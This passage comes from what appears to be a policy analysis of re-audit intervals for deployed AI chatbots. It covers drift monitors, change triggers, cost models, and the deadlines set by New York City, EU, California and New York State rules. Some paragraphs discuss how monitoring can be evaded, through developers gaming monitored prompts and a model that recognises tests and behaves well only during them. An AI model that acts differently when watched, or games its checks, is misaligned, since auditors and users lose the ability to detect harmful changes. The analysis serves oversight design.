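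In practice, a busy week on the provider's servers could raise several counts in a row and make false alarms more common than the table suggests, so an auditor should set the limit from the monitor's own past readings. Because the chart compares every day with the last audit, it can detect slow drift, which Chauvin and colleagues' day-to-day rule could not. But if the count settles at 11, just below the midpoint, the chart may take a long time to raise an alarm.

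An alarm shows that the outputs have changed, but the change may be harmless. If it is, the monitor has to record a new set of normal replies, or the alarm will keep sounding. A series of harmless changes can then add up to a harmful one, either by accident or because a developer exploits these resets. The results of any safety test that follows an alarm should therefore be compared with those of the last full audit, not with those from the previous alarm.

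### Triggers for different kinds of change

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty for the provider. These triggers would replace terms such as "material change", which appear in current rules with no threshold for how large a change has to be.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous ability | Carry out a full re-evaluation |
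| Behavioural drift | Replies to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, document search, routing, tools, computation per answer or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a set time |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because it needs no measurement. It also covers changes that rules about weights leave out. But it relies on the provider to report its own changes, and some of the faults described earlier came from changes the company did not know it had made, such as the return of old instructions to Grok's prompt. The drift trigger works without the provider's cooperation, since outsiders can test for drift through the API.

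Only the capability trigger leads to a new evaluation, and someone has to run the safety tests to find out whether it applies. A provider that weakened its filter for questions about weapons would have to disclose the change, but the proposal doesn't require anyone to test the changed system. A short safety test after every drift alarm and every component change would fill this gap.

Abraham and Bucknall set no firm threshold for drift and leave open which behaviours matter. They expect providers to resist because of the cost and the loss of flexibility. Their more serious objection is that a provider might optimise its system for the monitored prompts while behaviour drifts elsewhere. This could happen without cheating. If engineers check every update against the same published tests and fix whatever fails, the system will become better at those tests than at anything else.

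Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly, or giving qualified outsiders private tests, but concede that this would only reduce the problem. An alarm that a provider has learned to avoid stays silent, just as it would if the system had not changed. A schedule that relied on alarms alone could then go for years without an audit.

### A schedule for one chatbot

Suppose that a company's chatbot changes six times a year. One change is a new model, three are smaller updates that the company announces, and two are silent. One change in ten is harmful, whatever its kind, so there are 0.6 harmful changes a year. The schedule has five parts:

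- A monitor runs every day with the CUSUM limit of 12. It detects 70 percent of silent changes, after eight days on average, and gives 1.1 false alarms a year.
- A short safety test follows every alarm and every smaller update. It detects 80 percent of harmful changes, and wrongly reports a problem in 5 percent of tests on a harmless system.
- A full audit follows every new model and every short test that reports a problem.
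- Four times a year on average, at random, the auditor runs an unannounced short test with new questions through ordinary customer accounts. It has a 50 percent chance of finding a fault that earlier tests missed.
- If a year passes without a full audit, one takes place anyway.

All these rates are assumptions, as are the costs of $200,000 for a full audit, $5,000 for a short test and $10,000 a year for the monitor. As in the earlier cost example, a full audit finds every fault, and each harmful change causes $10 million of damage a year until someone finds it.

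*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* offers a template for the short test. It uses 30 questions, each in six wordings, to test whether a model accepts human oversight, and 35 questions in a single wording to test how it handles harmful requests. The method can reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points, and the paper found that adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge of the answers. It also recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. In one experiment, a small reasoning model was trained on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers seemed no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, answers became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose, so a customer who turns reasoning off to save money would get the worse answers. Results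 should also be reported separately for each behaviour, because a single overall score would have missed this change.

The number of full audits depends on how often something triggers one. New models account for one a year. Short tests find real faults about 0.4 times a year and report false ones about 0.5 times. If these 1.9 triggers a year arrive at random, there is about a 15 percent chance that none occurs within a year of the last audit and the time limit takes effect. With *v* triggers a year and a limit of one year, the average number of audits a year is

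*v* / (1 − e^(−*v*))

which is 2.2 in this case.

The next table shows how harmful changes come to light. The delay runs until the start of the test that finds the fault.

| How a harmful change comes to light | Number a year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full audit of a new model | 0.10 | None |
| Short test after a smaller update | 0.24 | None |
| Short test after an alarm | 0.11 | 8 days |
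| Later, in an unannounced check or full audit | 0.15 | 80 days |
| All harmful changes | 0.60 | 21 days |

The 80 days in the fourth row depend on two ways of finding a missed fault later. Four unannounced checks a year, each with a 50 percent chance of finding the fault, give a rate of two discoveries a year. Triggered audits happen at a rate of 1.9 a year. Together they would take an average of 94 days to find the fault, and the one-year limit reduces this to 80.

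| | Annual audit alone | Combined schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Full audits a year | 1 | 2.2 |
| Short tests a year | 0 | 9.5 |
| Cost of testing a year | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Average time a harmful change goes unnoticed | 6 months | 21 days |
| Expected harm a year | $3 million | $350,000 |

Part of the improvement comes from spending more, and the rest comes from testing at the right time. If the auditor spent the same $500,000 on evenly spaced full audits, there would be one every 4.8 months, and a harmful change would go unnoticed for an average of 73 days. More than half of the harmful changes arrive with an announced update, and a $5,000 test on the day of release finds most of those that do not involve a new model.

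The schedule is fairly robust to a developer who games the tests. If the developer optimised so thoroughly for the monitored prompts and the standard short test that neither ever found a fault, audits of new models, unannounced checks and the one-year limit would still work. The average delay would rise to about 71 days. Without the unannounced checks, the delay would be about 127 days. These checks cost only $20,000 a year and also reveal whether the company is reporting all of its changes.

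None of this helps if the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. Under either schedule, the fault would go unnoticed until users complained or an incident exposed it.

The one-year limit is a cap set separately from the balancing of costs. Abbas and colleagues argue that some harms, such as a severe medical error, have no defensible price. They leave these harms out of the sum of costs and cap their probability instead, and a deployment has to respect these caps before anyone compares its costs and benefits. The one-year limit similarly caps the time between audits. It applies even when no alarm has gone off and the cost formula would allow a longer wait, because the alarms may have failed.

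The system can also change again during a full audit. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If this chatbot's six changes a year happen at random, there is a 72 percent chance of at least one during an audit of that length. The company should keep the audited snapshot available until the work is finished, and the auditor should run the short test on both the snapshot and the live system on the day the report comes out.

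## What intervals do laws and company policies set?

Current rules set intervals of between three months and two years, mostly for paperwork rather than tests. New York City requires an independent audit every year, but only for bias in hiring tools. For the most advanced general-purpose models, a voluntary European code calls for a new risk assessment at least every six months, with exceptions. California and New York State have passed laws on such models, but neither law requires an outside audit.

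A developer may have a duty to evaluate its model by testing it, to report what it found to a regulator or the public, or to be audited by letting an outsider do the testing. Laws often require reports without requiring audits, and it is easy to mistake a reporting deadline for a testing deadline.

### One year for hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or selects job candidates. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) prohibits an employer from using such a tool if more than a year has passed since its last bias audit. The law has been in effect since July 2023, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

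The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group. In the city's example, a tool selects 48 percent of men and 47 percent of women, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.98. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either. The employer must publish the audit's results and date on its website.

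The rule sets no minimum impact ratio. Other laws forbid discrimination, but under this one an employer could keep using a tool that selected women half as often as men, as long as it published the ratio and renewed the audit. The city therefore cannot have derived its audit interval from a tolerance, as the clock calculation does.

The rule does not require an earlier audit if the tool changes. Suppose that a hiring tool runs on Mistral Large 2411 and is audited on 26 February 2026. Facchini records that Mistral announced the model's retirement the next day and withdrew it on 31 May. The employer would have to switch to another model, but the audit would still count until 26 February 2027, almost nine months after the model it described was withdrawn. A lawyer might argue that the switch created a new tool, but the rule does not define when a changed tool becomes a new one.

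Even a recent audit can reflect an old version of the tool. Auditors must use records of the tool's real decisions if there are enough, and in one of the city's examples, an employer has three years of records. Suppose a tool selected half of all men and half of all women for 34 months, then an update cut the share for women to 30 percent, and the audit took place two months later. The impact ratio for women since the update is 0.60, but the ratio for all three years is 0.98 if the number of applicants was the same each month. The rule doesn't require the auditor to separate the records from before and after an update.

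Small groups cause the opposite problem. In another of the city's examples, two groups have only four candidates each. One person's score moves such a group's result by 25 percentage points, so a comparison with the previous year's audit would mostly reflect chance.

A one-year certificate suits a tool that changes slowly or whose owner decides when it changes. It was more reasonable to assume that a tool met one of these conditions in 2021, when the city passed the law, than it is to assume this about a tool built on a language model that another company runs.

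### Six months, with exceptions, in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones, to evaluate those models, but it doesn't say how often. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives specific intervals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign it must comply in some other way.

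A signatory to the code must send the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. The update must be based on a full risk assessment, but the company may reuse parts of the last one that are still appropriate. As part of that assessment, qualified outside evaluators must run tests in addition to the company's own. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

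This is the closest any of these rules comes to setting a re-evaluation interval for advanced models, but it has exceptions. A company does not have to provide the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It does not need outside evaluators if the model meets that "similarly safe or safer" standard, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

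The exception for an unchanged model depends on the company knowing that nothing has changed. Anthropic needed weeks to find faults in how it served its models in 2025, so a company could claim this exception in good faith and be wrong. An unchanged model can also become more dangerous when someone discovers a new jailbreak. The code separately requires a company to update its report if outside developments undermine the earlier tests, but the deadline is only "a reasonable amount of time".

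Under the exception for similarly safe models, the reference model must either have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. A company therefore can't easily excuse a long series of small increases in risk by comparing each version only with the one before. The weakness is that older models can serve as references without having gone through the code's assessment.

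Some changes to a model bring the next assessment forward. If a company deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its case that the risks are acceptable, it must finish a new assessment before it releases the change. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computation per answer, so the duty also covers changes that leave the model's weights as they were. A company can't assess accidental changes in advance.

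The code also requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. Each company decides when to run them, based on time, training compute, the number of users or another measure, and must justify its choice. Companies must also review their whole safety framework every 12 months, or earlier if there is reason to think it no longer works. Serious incidents have the shortest deadlines, from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

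The Commission's powers to demand information, examine models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. They will require the company that supplies such a system to monitor it for as long as it is in use. Facchini points out that the company may have built the system on another firm's model, and finds no notice period in the Act for changes to that model.

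### Reports without audits in California and New York State

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from developers of frontier models (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

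These developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. The review covers written procedures, so a company could complete it without testing any model. The developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report summarises the company's risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but a company could lawfully report that none did.

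Each developer's framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer that sets a high threshold will have fewer reports to write. Developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep the wording loose.

The shortest interval in the law is three months, which is how often a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. This deadline applies only to the summary, not the assessment itself, and the company may propose another reasonable schedule.

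The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly the same as California's law. It requires the same yearly review, reports on new and substantially modified models, and three-monthly summaries, except that the state must agree to any other schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and renew a statement about their ownership and contact details every two years. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

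Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act included a third-party audit, but the final version left it out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California has since begun to regulate auditors instead. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. One covers how outside organisations can verify AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Under the version of the bill that CalMatters published, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on choosing and regulating the verifiers. California will then have approved auditors, but SB 53 does not require any frontier developer to hire one.

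Both state laws are based on the assumptions that risk changes when a developer releases a model and that the developer can tell which releases matter. A developer could change a system prompt or weaken a filter without reporting it. Congress might override both laws, as the White House has urged.

### Changes approved in advance, and certificates for management

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases new reviews of medical devices on the kind of change made, not on the time since the last review. Since the end of 2022, a manufacturer has been able to include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application for a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A significant change outside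 the plan normally requires a new application.

For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in X-ray images might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, on condition that it still finds at least 95 percent of the tumours in a fixed test set. In this invented example, the regulator has agreed to the 95 percent threshold in advance, whereas Local Law 144 has no such threshold. The manufacturer does the testing, so the plan is not an outside audit. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

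The method requires the developer to list the changes and the ways they might do harm, which is feasible for a program with one task. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot could list planned updates to its filters, but a plan based on OpenAI's tests for GPT-4o would have allowed the sycophantic update of April 2025.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate lasts three years, and an outside auditor from the certifying body returns at least once a year for a "surveillance audit". The auditor checks whether the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. A company could pass without the auditor testing how its chatbot responds to dangerous requests. A yearly audit relies on a well-run organisation to notice and deal with changes in its models between visits.

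| Rule | Longest interval between tests | What brings a test or report forward | Who tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 1 year | Nothing | Independent auditor | In force since July 2023 |
| EU Code of Practice | 6 months, with exceptions | Material changes, incidents, new evidence | Developer and usually outsiders | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| California, SB 53 | None | New or substantially modified model | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
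| New York State, RAISE Act | None | New or substantially modified model | Developer | In force from January 2027 |
| US medical-device plans | None | Significant change outside the plan | Manufacturer | Available since December 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 1 year, for management only | Complaints or major changes | Certifying body | Voluntary |

### Months, computing power and capability

AI companies' own policies have set evaluation intervals by "effective compute" as well as by time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever a model's effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.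 Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. All three companies have since revised these policies.

An interval in compute converts to months if the growth rate is known. If effective compute grows by a factor of *k* a year, it grows by a factor of *F* in

*T* = ln *F* / ln *k*

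years. With fourfold growth a year, a doubling takes six months, a fourfold increase a year, and a sixfold increase about 15 and a half months. If growth speeds up to sixteenfold a year, all three times halve and nobody has to amend the policy. That is the main advantage over a fixed number of months.

The disadvantage of measuring intervals in compute is that many changes to a deployed system use no training compute. When old instructions returned to Grok's prompt in July 2025, its effective compute did not change, so an interval measured in compute would not have ended any sooner. These intervals were meant for the development of new models and are of little help in deciding how long a deployed model can go without an audit.

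Capability is a more relevant trigger, because a more capable model can do more harm. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 dropped the doubling rule and covers new frontier models, as well as smaller updates if their capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly. As with Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger, someone must already be running cheaper tests to notice the rise, so the real interval is the time between those tests.

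Google DeepMind's 2024 framework proposed an alert level below each dangerous level of capability, far enough below that a model would not reach the dangerous level before the next evaluation. This uses the clock formula in reverse, calculating the margin from the time between evaluations. If a model's score on a hacking test rises by at most five points a month and evaluations are three months apart, the alert level has to be 15 points below the dangerous level. Like the clock formula, this method fails if progress comes in jumps or speeds up.

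*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Nobody can calculate an audit interval, in any unit, from a risk tolerance that can't be measured.

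Many of the frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some later versions weakened commitments without explanation. The EU's code partly addresses this by requiring a dated list of changes to each framework, with reasons. The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, but a company has to write down its schedule if it wants outsiders to rely on it. SaferAI did the scoring, using a benchmark from its own earlier work.

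### How much notice providers give

A rule that ties audits to model changes works only if the auditor learns of a change in time. Facchini examined the public documents of five providers and of the host Together AI as they stood on 29 October 2026. The table shows the notice these companies state for retiring generally available models and the notice they gave for models in Facchini's audit.

| Provider | Stated notice | Notice given |
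|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months, for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months, for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet to compare |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Only the removal date of DeepSeek-V3.1 is known |
| Google | None | 3.5 months, for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

The provider gave half the notice it had stated in both cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or a notice period, and the providers can edit their documentation at any time. Facchini coded the documents alone, with help from a language model, but published a table of all 43 passages so others can check them.

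Facchini emphasises that no notice period is as long as the year for which a New York City audit counts. A model can therefore be retired while its audit is still legally valid. But auditors don't need a year's notice. If a retirement notice triggered a new audit, the notice period would only have to be long enough to audit the replacement. The EU code's 20 business days would fit into any of the periods in the table except Together AI's. An assessment as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would fit into OpenAI's three months but not into Anthropic's 60 days.

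Retirement notices also don't cover most changes made under a fixed model name. Of the providers, only Anthropic promises without restriction that a fixed name will keep the same model, and that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. On 1 July 2026, for instance, it returned Claude Fable 5 to service with the same weights and a new safety filter. The company documented the change, but an audit of the earlier configuration would not have tested the new filter.

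Facchini proposes re-auditing a model when it changes instead of at fixed intervals, and requiring providers to announce changes and name the exact model version in every response. Until that happens, Facchini thinks anyone who claims that an old audit is still valid should have to prove it. This would reverse New York City's rule, under which an audit counts for a year even if the model changes.

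Facchini also proposes auditing a property across all of a provider's successive models, since a bias they share may survive a change of model. The preference for founders from elite universities did survive in every successor, though its size and form changed. An employer could learn the likely direction of a model's bias from an audit of the whole series, but not the current impact ratio that Local Law 144 requires.

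### When a month covers more change

A fixed review interval covers more change if development speeds up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, the models improve as much in the EU code's six months as they used to in a year, and as much between yearly reviews as they used to in two years. Keeping the improvement between reviews constant would mean halving both intervals.

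When change speeds up, how much to shorten the interval between audits depends on whether changes become more frequent or larger. If twice as many changes of the same size arrive each month, the formulas for steady drift, a random walk and jumps all halve the interval. If changes arrive as often as before but are twice as large, the interval still halves under steady drift. It falls to a quarter under a random walk, where it is inversely proportional to the square of the typical change. For jumps, it stays the same unless more of them now exceed the tolerance.

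METR's estimate is about capabilities. It doesn't imply that the failure rate on dangerous requests is rising twice as fast, since safety training may have improved too. A fixed snapshot also doesn't change faster when its developer works faster on the next model. The estimate matters most for customers who use an alias, and for rules such as the EU code's that apply to whichever of a company's models is most capable. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from fully checking the estimate.

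Laws are slow to adjust to changes in the pace of AI development. The drafters' statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* recommends reviewing the EU code's safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If the pace of development doubled just after such a review, a six-month interval could in effect be twice as long as intended until the next review two years later.

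### The case for a date on the calendar

Even so, a simple calendar rule is easy to check, which a better-calculated one may not be. A New York City official can tell whether an employer's audit is out of date by comparing the date on the employer's website with today's date. To enforce a rule about "material" changes, the official would need to know what the provider changed, how much the tool's behaviour changed as a result, and whether that was enough to count as material. The company would have better information on all three.

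A 12-month deadline is also hard to dispute, whereas experts can disagree in good faith about whether a new filter substantially modifies a model, or whether a bias has grown when one measure rises and another falls. The audit comes due even if the company has failed to notice a change or would prefer not to report one.

Calendar rules can also be cheaper than requiring an audit after every update. Even at Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for the lowest level of assurance, full audits after each of six updates a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million in total. To avoid some of that cost, a provider might combine its updates into fewer, larger ones or delay a repair that would make the model safer, which it would have no reason to do if audits were yearly.

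But a simple rule still needs someone to enforce it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. A city that has trouble enforcing a rule based on two dates would probably do worse with one based on measurements of drift.

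The EU code shows that a law can combine fixed deadlines with triggers. A company must review its framework after 12 months or as soon as there is good reason to doubt the framework, whichever comes first. A dispute about whether the reason was good enough can therefore delay the review only until the 12 months are up. The same wording would work for model audits if the final date had no exceptions. The code does allow exceptions to its six-monthly model reports, so a company that keeps finding its model unchanged can put off the next assessment indefinitely.
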